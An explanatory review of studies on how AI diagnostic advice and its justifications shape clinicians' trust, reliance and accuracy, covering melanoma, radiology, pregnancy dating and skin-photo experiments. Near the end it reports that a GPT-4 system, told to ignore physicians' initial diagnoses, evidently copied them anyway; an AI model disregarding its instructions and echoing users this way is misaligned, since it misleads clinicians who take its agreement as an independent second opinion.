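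Two clinicians can also give the same trust rating for different reasons. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with psychologists at a Danish online clinic. It distinguishes intrinsic trust, which comes from finding the system's reasoning sensible, from extrinsic trust, which comes from its track record. A justification mainly builds intrinsic trust. If the stated reasons did not produce the diagnosis, that trust has little to do with how the system works. Local error rates, like those a hospital could collect for the pneumonia classifier, can support extrinsic trust. The psychologists valued the explanations but also wanted ongoing data on the system's performance.

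Few studies measure whether trust is deserved. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies, 57 of which measured trust. Of these, 41 used self-reports and 17 observed behavior, but only 6 measured calibration, such as how often trust was appropriate. Strong and colleagues warn against treating a rise in reported trust as evidence of appropriate reliance.

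### When more acceptance helps and when it harms

An invented example shows why. A clinician who rejects the system's advice makes her own diagnosis, which is right 60% of the time. Without a justification, she accepts 80% of the system's right advice and 40% of its wrong advice. With a justification, she accepts 95% and 70%. Her final accuracy is:

accuracy = R × (a + (1 − a) × 0.6) + (1 − R) × (1 − w) × 0.6

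Here R is the share of the system's advice that is right, a is the share of right advice she accepts, and w is the share of wrong advice she accepts. For a system that is right in 80% of cases, without a justification, this gives 0.8 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 80.8%. The table shows all four results, along with the share of cases with each kind of reliance:

| | System right in 80% of cases, no justification | Same system, with justification | System right in 60% of cases, no justification | Same system, with justification |
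|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 8% | 14% | 16% | 28% |
| Under-reliance | 16% | 4% | 12% | 3% |
| Appropriate reliance | 76% | 82% | 72% | 69% |
| **Final accuracy** | **80.8%** | **82.0%** | **69.6%** | **66.0%** |

The justification changes her behavior in the same way with both systems, but it raises her accuracy with the better one and lowers it with the worse one. Her accuracy would stay the same with a system that is right in 75% of cases. A trust questionnaire might well show the same increase for both systems, so higher trust is neither good nor bad in itself.

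Even with the better system, the justification makes her worse at telling right advice from wrong. The gap between her acceptance rates for right and wrong advice shrinks from 40 percentage points to 25. Her accuracy rises only because she defers more often to a system that is usually right. If she accepted all the right advice and rejected all the wrong advice, her accuracy would be 92%.

With the worse system, her accuracy is 66%, still better than the 60% she would achieve alone. A study that compared only those two conditions would show that a system with justifications helps, but not that the justifications themselves lowered her accuracy by 3.6 points.

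The example assumes she is equally accurate whether the system is right or wrong. In practice, the same cases may be hard for both her and the system. She would then lose less by accepting wrong advice and gain less by accepting right advice.

### Melanoma: more trust, similar accuracy

Chanda and colleagues ran one of the first large studies of how an AI system's explanations affect dermatologists. The dermatologists had to tell melanomas from harmless moles, first alone, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with its reasons as well. The system looks for features that dermatologists use, such as black dots near the edge, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. It lists these features and outlines them on the image. The features therefore determine the diagnosis, much as the rules did in MYCIN, but the dermatologist can't see how the network detected each one.

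| | Alone | With diagnosis | With diagnosis and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, averaged over melanomas and moles | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in own diagnosis (1 to 10) | – | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Trust in the system's diagnosis (1 to 10) | – | 6.7 | 7.0 |

The first column covers 109 clinicians and the others 116. Adding the reasons significantly increased confidence, trust and overall agreement. The changes in accuracy and in agreement with wrong advice could be due to chance.

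The paper reports that confidence rose by 12.25% and trust by 17.52%, but the average ratings in its table rose by only about 3 or 4%. The larger figures are probably averages of the percentage change for each image. That method exaggerates increases, because a change from 2 to 4 counts as +100% and a change from 4 to 2 as only −50%.

The reasons came with a statement of the system's confidence, but clinicians trusted the system about as much when it was uncertain (6.96) as when it was confident (6.95). They should have trusted it less when it was uncertain.

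Chanda and colleagues welcome the rise in trust because it could encourage doctors to adopt such systems. This is reasonable for their system, which was right 81% of the time in testing, compared with 66% for the clinicians. The same rise in trust would be harmful with a system less accurate than its users. A later eye-tracking study with 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, did find that accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher with explanations than with a standard AI system.

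### Pregnancy dating: more confidence, no clear change in trust

Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images of the fetal head. They judged 65 images unaided, then with an AI model's estimate, and then with the estimate and an explanation. The model compares parts of a new image with parts of images from its training data. The explanation showed up to four of these comparisons, which on average made up 80% of the model's reasoning, so it was reasonably faithful.

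| | Alone | With estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (days) | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Confidence in own estimate (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Agreement with the model | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |

Between the last two columns, only the increase in confidence was statistically significant. It may have come from practice, because everyone saw the explanations in the third round. With ten participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on trust or reliance.

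Individual results varied widely around the averages. Six participants became more accurate with explanations and four became less accurate. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% of images to 98%, and their average error fell by 7.1 days. Another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their average error rose by 4.4 days. This participant stopped looking at the model's estimates, commenting that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Participants who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as experience or opinions about AI, predicted who would benefit.

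The model's average error was 9.4 days, so most participants would have done better to rely on it more. Even with explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance. Sonographers normally date a pregnancy by measuring the fetus, and none of the participants had training in judging age by eye. Some also found the comparisons confusing because the highlighted areas did not seem to match the image they were assessing.

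### Breast cancer: less accuracy, no clear change in trust

Rezaeian and colleagues tested whether more detailed explanations work better. They had 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, classify breast images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians began without help, then used four versions of a system that gave progressively more information, judging ten images each time:

| What the system showed | Accuracy compared with diagnosis alone |
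|---|---|
| Diagnosis | – |
| Diagnosis and probabilities | About the same |
| The above, plus the tumor's location | 7.3 points lower |
| The above, plus areas of high and low confidence | 6.8 points lower |

Clinicians were more accurate with each of the four versions than without help, but the two most detailed versions helped less. Trust did not differ significantly between versions, so measuring trust alone would not have revealed the drop in accuracy. The clinicians took longer with the most detailed version and found it harder to understand than the simplest one. However, they all used the versions in the same order, so tiredness may explain part of the drop in accuracy.

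Clinicians in this study rated their agreement with the system on one slider and their trust in it on another, which probably helps to explain the correlation of 0.85 between the two. They had to give their own diagnosis only if they disagreed, so accepting the advice was slightly less work than rejecting it.

### Mixed results across studies

Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. The effects of adding explanations varied widely:

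| | Increased | No change | Decreased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and related attitudes (10 studies) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Performance (13 studies) | 5 | 6 | 2 |

A decrease in trust can be a good result. In two of the three studies that found a decrease, trust fell when the system explained wrong advice. In other studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. An earlier review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, as described by Kelly and colleagues, also found mixed effects. Explanations could increase trust when they were clear, concise and clinically relevant, but had no effect or reduced it when they were confusing or did not suit the task.

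Only 5 of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed measured attitudes, behavior and performance together. When performance doesn't improve, the other studies often can't show whether clinicians ignored good advice or accepted bad advice, and these problems need opposite remedies. Jackson and colleagues recommend measuring all three and aiming for "appropriate trust" instead of more trust. Only two of the studies took place in real clinical settings, and only one followed how clinicians' use of a system changed over time.

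### Wrong advice that survives contrary evidence

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether clinicians correct misplaced trust in AI as they see what happens to their patients. They ran two experiments, with 105 and 118 people who said they worked as doctors. Each participant saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, decided whether to give each one a new drug, and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered. Labels attributed to an AI system described half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive. The labels were wrong, because the drug had the same effect in both groups.

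| | Experiment 1: the drug works | Experiment 2: the drug is useless |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with and without the drug | 70% and 20% | 70% and 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Barely sensitive" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effect in "highly sensitive" patients (0 to 100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effect in "barely sensitive" patients (0 to 100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
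| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the doctors' decisions made the labels look right. They gave the drug to fewer "barely sensitive" patients, so only about 48% of that group would have recovered, compared with about 65% of the "highly sensitive" group. To discover the mistake, a doctor had to compare only the patients who got the drug. In the second experiment, the doctors' decisions could not mislead them this way, because 70% of patients recovered whatever the doctor did. The doctors still rated the drug about 20 points higher for the "highly sensitive" group, and that gap is the best measure of the labels' effect. The high ratings overall are less surprising, since people often overrate a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway.

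Something similar could happen with the woman with swollen ankles. If she has kidney disease but the system diagnoses heart failure, her clinician might prescribe a diuretic, a drug that removes excess fluid. Diuretics can reduce swelling in both conditions, so her improvement would seem to confirm the wrong diagnosis.

In the first experiment, the doctors also rated the AI system's reliability, at 3.65 out of 5 on average. Those who gave higher ratings did not follow the labels more closely. Here too, a questionnaire did not predict behavior, although most studies in Jackson's review that measured attitudes beforehand found that those attitudes predicted whether clinicians accepted advice.

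The experiments are only indirect evidence about diagnosis. The labels were about response to treatment and came without reasons, and the doctors knew nothing else about the patients. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been a sensible response to an unfamiliar disease. But the doctors learned the result of every decision immediately, an advantage clinicians often lack.

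### When the system outperforms the clinician

Under-reliance becomes a greater danger than over-reliance when a system is much more accurate than the people using it. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study of MAI-DxO, a system of several AI agents that question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the possible diagnoses, as a panel of doctors would. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the physicians.

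Suppose a physician who is right 36% of the time gets advice from a system that is right 83% of the time. As in the earlier example, she accepts 80% of its right advice and 40% of its wrong advice. Her final accuracy is 76%, far above her 36% alone but below the 83% she would reach by always accepting the advice. She is three times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice, but wrong advice is so rare that the system is right in 62% of the cases where she rejects it. To beat 83%, she would have to be almost nine times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice.

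The justification that raised this physician's acceptance rates to 95% and 70% would increase her accuracy from 76% to 82%, even though it would make her worse at telling good advice from bad. Patients would benefit from her greater trust, and would benefit slightly more if she accepted all the advice without judging it.

The Microsoft figures do not justify automatically accepting the system's diagnoses in a clinic. The Chinese news report *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (凤凰网, 2026) says the comparison did not include the specialists who usually handle such difficult cases. *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients' health, and that a hospital study is planned. The published figures also compare the system alone with physicians alone, so they don't show how physicians would use its advice.

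The appropriate level of reliance can also change without the clinician noticing. 凤凰网 reports that much of the system's accuracy came from the underlying language models, and that it did best with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If a hospital ran the same system on a weaker model, the screen might look the same while the advice became less reliable.

Even if the average held in practice, 17 of every 100 diagnoses on the hardest cases would be wrong, and the average does not identify which ones. A clinician can do better than accepting every diagnosis if she has information about a case that the system lacks. For example, if the system never received the 70-year-old woman's urine test, its 80% accuracy on emergency cases is a poor guide to whether it is right about her.

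## Whether justifications help clinicians catch wrong diagnoses

To outperform a system that is usually right, a clinician has to reject some of its wrong diagnoses without rejecting too many of its right ones. Justifications are supposed to help her do this by letting her notice bad reasons and decide against the diagnosis. Few studies have tested whether this happens. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found 34 studies that measured how explanations affect decision-making, and 23 of them reported a benefit. Only six studies measured safety. Two of those found a benefit, two found harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect.

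### What an experiment has to vary

An experiment on this question has to vary both whether clinicians see reasons and whether the diagnosis is right. These invented figures show why:

| | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasons | 80% | 40% |
| With reasons that merely persuade | 90% | 50% |
| With reasons that help clinicians judge | 90% | 20% |

If the researchers used only correct diagnoses, the last two rows would look the same. Overall accuracy can't reliably distinguish them either, because persuasion can raise it too.

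The diagnoses also have to be the same with and without reasons, or one group may do better because it got better advice. This is hard to arrange with a language model, since asking it for reasons can change its diagnosis.

Finally, a study needs enough wrong diagnoses. If each group has 25 clinicians and each clinician sees two wrong diagnoses, the researchers have only 50 decisions per group to compare. If one group follows 20 of its wrong diagnoses and the other follows 15, the difference could easily be due to chance.

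### Earlier experiments

In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues published an experiment of this kind, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 hospital clinicians whether patients with acute breathing failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some of the AI advice came from a standard model and some from deliberately biased ones, such as a model that favored pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the areas of the X-ray that had supposedly influenced the model. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change in percentage points:

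| | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models' maps highlighted medically irrelevant areas, which should have warned clinicians just as a faithful justification like "chest tube present" would. But the maps reduced the harm by only about two points, a difference that could be due to chance.

An experiment in 2022 compared two kinds of explanation among 220 American physicians. Most were still in training, and 132 were radiologists. Each read eight chest X-rays with advice that experts had prepared to imitate an AI system. The advice gave the right diagnosis for six X-rays and a wrong one for two. Some physicians saw a box around the suspicious area, and the others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison.

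| Physicians' accuracy | Box | Typical X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| When the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| When the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes clearly helped when the advice was right, but physicians did badly with both kinds of explanation when it was wrong. One X-ray showed a dislocated joint between the collarbone and the breastbone. All 75 physicians who saw this diagnosis with a box got the case right. Of another 23 who saw a box with a wrong diagnosis (a thickened patch of lung lining), only three got it right.

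Physicians also accepted advice more quickly when it came with a box, whether or not the advice was right. They did not rate the boxes as significantly more useful, so they may not have noticed the effect. Everyone saw some kind of explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either kind was better than none.

In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser et al., 2024), 85 healthcare practitioners judged chest X-rays with AI advice that was explained by text, heat maps or both. Text explanations led to significant over-reliance on the advice, and adding a heat map reduced that over-reliance. Explanations were most useful when right answers came with sound reasons and wrong answers came with visibly faulty ones. The third premise depends on this match, but a language model can write equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers.

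Experiments with dermatologists have also had mixed results. When Chanda and colleagues added reasons to melanoma diagnoses, this did not clearly change how often dermatologists agreed with wrong diagnoses. In the later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations slightly improved accuracy. The dermatologists paused on more points when they disagreed with the system, so disagreement seems to have made them look harder. But the gain could have come from accepting more right diagnoses, catching more wrong ones, or both.

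### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

The most encouraging result comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed their own diagnoses, 2,020 in all. The researchers randomly assigned 24 of them to work without AI and the rest to receive one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, with its mistakes left in:

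| Advice | Radiologists | Average length | Share of GPT-4's diagnoses that were right | Radiologists' gain over no AI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 24 | 63 words | 75% | 5.0 |
| Five possible diagnoses with short reasons | 30 | 209 words | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 189 words | 80% | 12.2 |

Only step-by-step reasoning produced a statistically significant gain. Radiologists who received it also did significantly better than those who received the plain answer (by 7.2 points) or the list (by 9.7 points). The plain answer often included a brief reason or restated the case, so its comparison with step-by-step reasoning is partly between short and long explanations.

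In one case, a 59-year-old woman had a painful eye that had been blind for years. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket and tumors in her liver. GPT-4's step-by-step answer correctly identified melanoma of the eye, with the explanation that the long blindness suggested an old disease in that eye. The model's list of five diagnoses put metastatic carcinoma first and left out melanoma.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses can look complete and so discourage physicians from considering others. The right diagnosis came first in 13 of the 20 cases and second in three. It was missing from the list in the other four, so the last three places never contained it.

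The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Their own figures support this only in comparison with the list:

| Advice | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| First diagnosis on the list | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

The figures are ranges because the researchers reported cases with correct and incorrect explanations separately. With step-by-step reasoning, radiologists followed more right diagnoses than with the plain answer, and about as many wrong ones. The result for wrong diagnoses is based on only four cases, or 92 decisions, so there could still be a moderate difference in either direction.

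The radiologists also didn't seem to react to mistakes in the explanations. When a diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation was right, they followed it 90.8% of the time if the explanation was correct and 94.0% if it was not. They may have recognized the diagnosis from the scan and paid little attention to the explanation, in which case the explanation wasn't what helped them judge the diagnosis.

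### Better reasons or better advice

Asking GPT-4 to reason in steps also changed its diagnoses. With step-by-step reasoning, it was right in 16 of the 20 cases, compared with 15 for the plain answer and 13 for the first diagnosis on the list. The radiologists who saw this reasoning therefore got more accurate diagnoses as well as longer explanations.

The better advice could explain some or all of these differences in accuracy. With the plain answer, radiologists got nearly 90% of cases right when GPT-4 was right. When it was wrong, they followed it in about 30% of cases, so they got at most about 70% right, and perhaps far fewer. By a rough calculation, one more right diagnosis from GPT-4 in every 20 cases would therefore account for about 1 to 4.5 points of the 7.2-point difference. For the list, the better advice would add about 6 to 13 points, which could account for the whole 9.7-point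 difference.

Spitzer and colleagues dealt with this problem in two ways. First, they used a statistical model that accounted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right. Radiologists still did better with step-by-step reasoning, with the odds of a correct answer about 1.7 times as high as with the plain answer. For a radiologist who would be right 75% of the time with the plain answer, that means about 83%. But this adjustment doesn't fully correct the comparison, because the three kinds of advice were wrong on different numbers of cases and some cases are harder than others.

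Second, they looked only at cases in which all three kinds of advice had right diagnoses and explanations, or all three had wrong ones:

| | Radiologists' accuracy in these cases |
|---|---|
| No AI | 77.6% |
| Plain answer | 89.6% |
| List of five | 95.8% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 94.0% |

In this check, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage, and the list did slightly better. The researchers point out that the check leaves out the cases where AI support made the most difference. It also has less data, so it could miss a real effect. But it is the fairest comparison of the formats because the advice was closest to equal.

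The groups were also small enough that a few unusually good radiologists could have affected the result. When the researchers accounted for experience and other differences between participants, the advantage over the plain answer was no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The study is good evidence that radiologists do better when GPT-4 is instructed to reason in steps, which may be all a hospital needs to know when choosing how to set up a system. But the study is much weaker evidence that reading the reasons helped radiologists catch mistakes. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups, so the radiologists could have improved just by accepting more of its diagnoses.

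### Written reasons for skin diagnoses

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, avoided this problem by using the same classifiers' diagnoses with every kind of explanation. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, gives the same main results for lay people as the preprint, rounded to whole numbers.

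Participants saw a classifier's diagnosis with either a confidence score or one of three explanations: a heat map, three similar images, or reasons written by GPT-4V, a vision-language model. GPT-4V received the photograph and the classifier's label and had to explain that label, whether it was right or wrong, so its reasons were post-hoc explanations of another model's diagnosis.

In the first experiment, 623 lay people judged whether photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each judged 12 images, and the classifier was right about ten of them. Without AI, participants were right 69.7% of the time. The table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points:

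| What lay people saw | When the classifier was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Formats that helped more when the classifier was right also did more harm when it was wrong, as we would expect if they worked by persuading clinicians. If we look only at wrong diagnoses, the extra harm from written reasons could be due to chance. But the gap between the effects of right and wrong diagnoses was significantly wider with written reasons than with the diagnosis alone.

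Lay people's accuracy still improved most overall with written reasons (7.7 points, against 4.8 with the diagnosis alone), because the classifier was usually right. They didn't seem to notice when the text was poor. Three dermatologists rated the explanations, and when the diagnosis was right but the explanation was rated low, text improved accuracy by 9 to 12 points more than the other two kinds of explanation did.

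The written reasons rarely included invented signs. In one example, the classifier labelled an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote, "The shape of one half does not match the other half". A lay person could check this against the photograph and see that it was accurate. But harmless moles can be asymmetrical too, so the sign supports melanoma less than it seems to. The evidence was real and came from the right patient, as the second premise requires, but it still helped to mislead people.

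In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians did a harder task. They looked at 12 photographs of skin diseases and entered up to three possible diagnoses for each. The classifier was right in about 9.5 of the 12 cases on average. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time.

| What physicians saw | Gain in accuracy of first diagnosis (points) |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence | 25.8 |
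| Heat map | 21.6 |
| Similar images | 21.0 |
| Written reasons | 17.7 |

Written reasons helped physicians least, and wrong diagnoses from the classifier hardly changed their accuracy. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news article by Zewe, reports that clinicians recognized the AI's mistakes and did best without any explanation. But the preprint doesn't establish that explanations made clinicians perform worse, because the 8.1-point difference between written reasons and the diagnosis alone was not statistically significant.

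Written reasons helped physicians in one way, by making their confidence match their accuracy better, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08 without AI. The benefit remained when the classifier was wrong, whereas the other formats weakened the match. This could matter because a physician who is unsure of a wrong diagnosis is more likely to order a test or refer the patient. But the 153 physicians were divided among four formats, so the 0.49 correlation comes from a few dozen people at most. Among lay people, written reasons weakened the match when the classifier was wrong.

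### Tests that are too hard or too easy

The physicians may have seemed to resist wrong advice largely because the task was difficult. Their accuracy started at 11.5%, so it could not fall by more than 11.5 points.

The physicians also had few correct answers that wrong AI advice could change. The 153 physicians saw about 2.5 wrong diagnoses each, or roughly 380 in all. If they would have got 11.5% of those cases right without AI, that is about 44 correct answers, or 11 for each format. Wrong advice could have turned half of these into errors without producing a clear result. The lay people had nearly 870 correct answers that wrong advice could change, if they were as accurate on those images as on the rest.

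Accuracy also stays the same when a physician switches from one wrong answer to another. Suppose a patient has the rash of Lyme disease, and the physician first types "eczema". The classifier suggests pityriasis rosea, a different rash, and she changes her answer to match. She has followed wrong advice, but both answers count as wrong. To detect this kind of over-reliance, researchers would have to count how often physicians adopted the classifier's wrong diagnosis.

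In Zewe's article, Xu explains the result by saying that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI against her training. That is plausible for experts, but in this experiment the physicians' own first diagnosis was wrong almost nine times out of ten. Even with AI, they put the right disease first in only 33% of cases and among their three diagnoses in about 60%, although the classifier was right in about 79%. Many of them may simply have been cautious about all the advice, right or wrong.

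The researchers also gave the same task to 320 medical students, who relied on the classifier more. Columbia DBMI presents this as evidence that clinical experience protects against wrong advice. The result does help rule out the possibility that the lay people's results were due entirely to the difference in tasks. But one of the measures is ambiguous. The researchers counted people as deferential if they were right only when the classifier was right. A student who didn't know the diseases well enough to correct any of the classifier's mistakes would count as deferential even if she was suspicious of its advice.

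A test can also be too easy. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 22 general practitioners each diagnosed 40 lung cases with a conversational AI system. The system explained its diagnoses with a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. In half of the cases, the researchers used a version that gave wrong suggestions more often.

The doctors read each case before seeing the advice, then chose from three possible answers. They were right 97.5% of the time with the more reliable version and 95.5% with the less reliable one. The explanation's format did not significantly affect accuracy, but the doctors made only about 31 mistakes in 880 answers, too few to show much about four formats. They evidently caught most of the wrong suggestions with every format. The study had no group that saw no explanation, so we can't tell whether the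 explanations helped. The doctors trusted the system most when it used highlighted text, so here too trust differed without a clear difference in accuracy.

The most informative cases would be ones that clinicians often but not always diagnose correctly without AI, as in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. Using the AI could then make their diagnoses either worse or better.

### Why the two main studies differ

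Spitzer's radiologists did best with long written reasons, while Xu's primary care physicians gained least from them. The experiments differed in several ways:

| | Spitzer and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | Radiologists reading scans | Primary care physicians judging skin photographs |
| Information about the patient | Short case description and scans | Photograph only |
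| Source of the written reasons | GPT-4 gave the diagnosis and the reasons together | GPT-4V explained a classifier's diagnosis |
| Compared with | Plain answer, often with a brief reason | Diagnosis and confidence score |
| Same diagnoses in both groups? | No | Yes |
| Effect of written reasons on accuracy (95% confidence interval) | +7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2) | −8.1 points (−20.7 to 4.4) |

Both confidence intervals include a benefit of 1 to 4 points, so the studies may conflict less than their headline results suggest. The better advice in the step-by-step group could also explain part of the difference.

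If the conflict is real, how the justifications were produced could help explain it. A model that reasons about a case before answering may write steps that influence its diagnosis, so a weak diagnosis may come with visibly weak steps. GPT-4V instead had to defend a label it was given and was instructed to list only criteria it was certain of. This setup encouraged a confident tone and did nothing to elicit evidence for another disease.

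But Spitzer's example of step-by-step reasoning gives the diagnosis before the reasons. Those reasons are therefore also post-hoc, even though they come from the same model, so the source of the reasons is probably not the whole explanation.

The clinicians' expertise may matter more. The radiologists were working in their own field and had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. A radiologist can judge whether a finding on a scan fits a disease and what else it might suggest. A primary care physician who recognizes few of the skin diseases may be able to confirm that a rash is red and scaly without knowing that several diseases look that way, so a longer argument may not help her much.

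Spitzer's radiologists also had more information to check the reasons against. If GPT-4 wrote that a patient's eye had been blind for years, they could look for this in the case description. In the skin experiment, most of the reasons described the photograph. Whether a border is irregular is often a matter of judgment, and being told that it is irregular may change how a person sees it.

None of these experiments tested the explanations separately. A better test would give specialists and generalists identical diagnoses, with and without reasons, and with and without the patient's history. It would also include far more than four wrong diagnoses. For the 70-year-old woman, researchers might check whether clinicians who read a good argument for heart failure are more likely to find the abnormal urine test, or less likely to look for it.

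### The system's record on similar cases

A clinician can also learn when to doubt a diagnosis from the system's past mistakes. The system's record on similar patients can show which diagnoses are most likely to be wrong. Its overall accuracy is of limited use for this because the figure is the same for every patient.

Suppose a system has been right in 80% of all cases, but in only 27 (54%) of 50 earlier patients with swollen ankles, an old heart attack and heavy protein in the urine. The woman's clinician would learn from the second figure that the system is less accurate for patients like her. The clinician could then give its diagnosis less weight and test the woman's kidneys, even if the written reasons were persuasive and did not reveal how the system reached the diagnosis.

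This information differs from the similar images in Xu's experiments. Those images all had the same diagnosis that the classifier had given, so they supported it whether it was right or wrong. A useful record would include similar cases that the system had misdiagnosed.

Such a record needs confirmed diagnoses and a sensible definition of similarity. With 50 patients, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 68%. A narrower definition would make the patients more like her but leave fewer of them, making the estimate less certain.

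## Justifications in clinical work: timing, time spent and legal duties

Clinicians in an experiment usually have one case to consider, and their mistakes harm no one. The doctor of the 70-year-old woman with swollen ankles has other patients waiting, alerts on her screen and responsibility for the decision. Time pressure makes a justification harder to check, but some of its claims are easier to check because the doctor can question and examine the patient and order tests. The hospital can also decide when the advice appears.

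### Advice before or after the clinician's own diagnosis

A clinician who sees the AI's diagnosis before forming her own may look mainly for evidence that fits it, while one who commits to her own diagnosis first may be slow to give it up. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders. In the trial, 70 American physicians, 39 of them still in training, had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to collaborate.

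One group of physicians saw the system's diagnoses before giving their own. The other group made their diagnoses first, using ordinary resources such as Google and PubMed, then gave them to the system and could revise them. In both groups, the system could compare its diagnoses with the physician's and list the evidence for and against each.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 75% |
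| Physicians with the system's opinion second | 82% |
| Physicians with the system's opinion first | 85% |
| System alone | 87% |

These percentages are shares of the points on a 19-point scale that includes points for good evidence and sensible next steps, so 85% does not mean that 85% of the diagnoses were right. The 75% comes from the second group's first answers. It is a fair baseline for the group that saw the system first, but some of the second group's 7-percentage-point gain could have come from looking at the case again.

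The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the system first scored 8.9 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 16 points. In the other group, consulting the system raised the score for these decisions in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. All the physicians could see reasons, so the trial doesn't show how much the reasons contributed.

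The trial also showed that asking the clinician first can influence the system's diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, the system listed all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them beforehand, but only 3% when it had not. The researchers had told the system to ignore the physician's answers, but it evidently did not always do so. Its agreement with the physician is then only partly a second opinion, as when it copies a diagnosis from the notes. Developers could prevent this by having the system produce its diagnoses before it receives the physician's.

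Xu and colleagues' experiment with skin photographs also varied whether physicians saw the AI's advice before or after making their own diagnosis. Among primary care physicians who received written explanations, showing the advice first raised the share who were fully deferential (right only when the AI was right) by 19.0 percentage points. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. But they divided 153 physicians among eight groups, so 19 points corresponds to only three or four people. Final accuracy did not differ significantly by order.

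A third comparison suggests the opposite. *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested PULSE, an agent that searches PubMed for evidence on its candidate diagnoses. Five junior specialists diagnosed 82 difficult hormone disorders, then reviewed PULSE's output and revised their answers. Three other junior specialists had the output from the start.

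| | Output shown after | Output shown from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis first | 48–56% | 45–60% |
| Correlation with PULSE's results | 0.72–0.88 | 0.29–0.60 |

Here the specialists who committed to a diagnosis before seeing the system's answer ended up closer to that answer. The groups were so small that this may reflect differences between the specialists more than the order of the steps. Still, committing first does not guarantee independence, because a clinician can drop her own diagnosis when she sees another.

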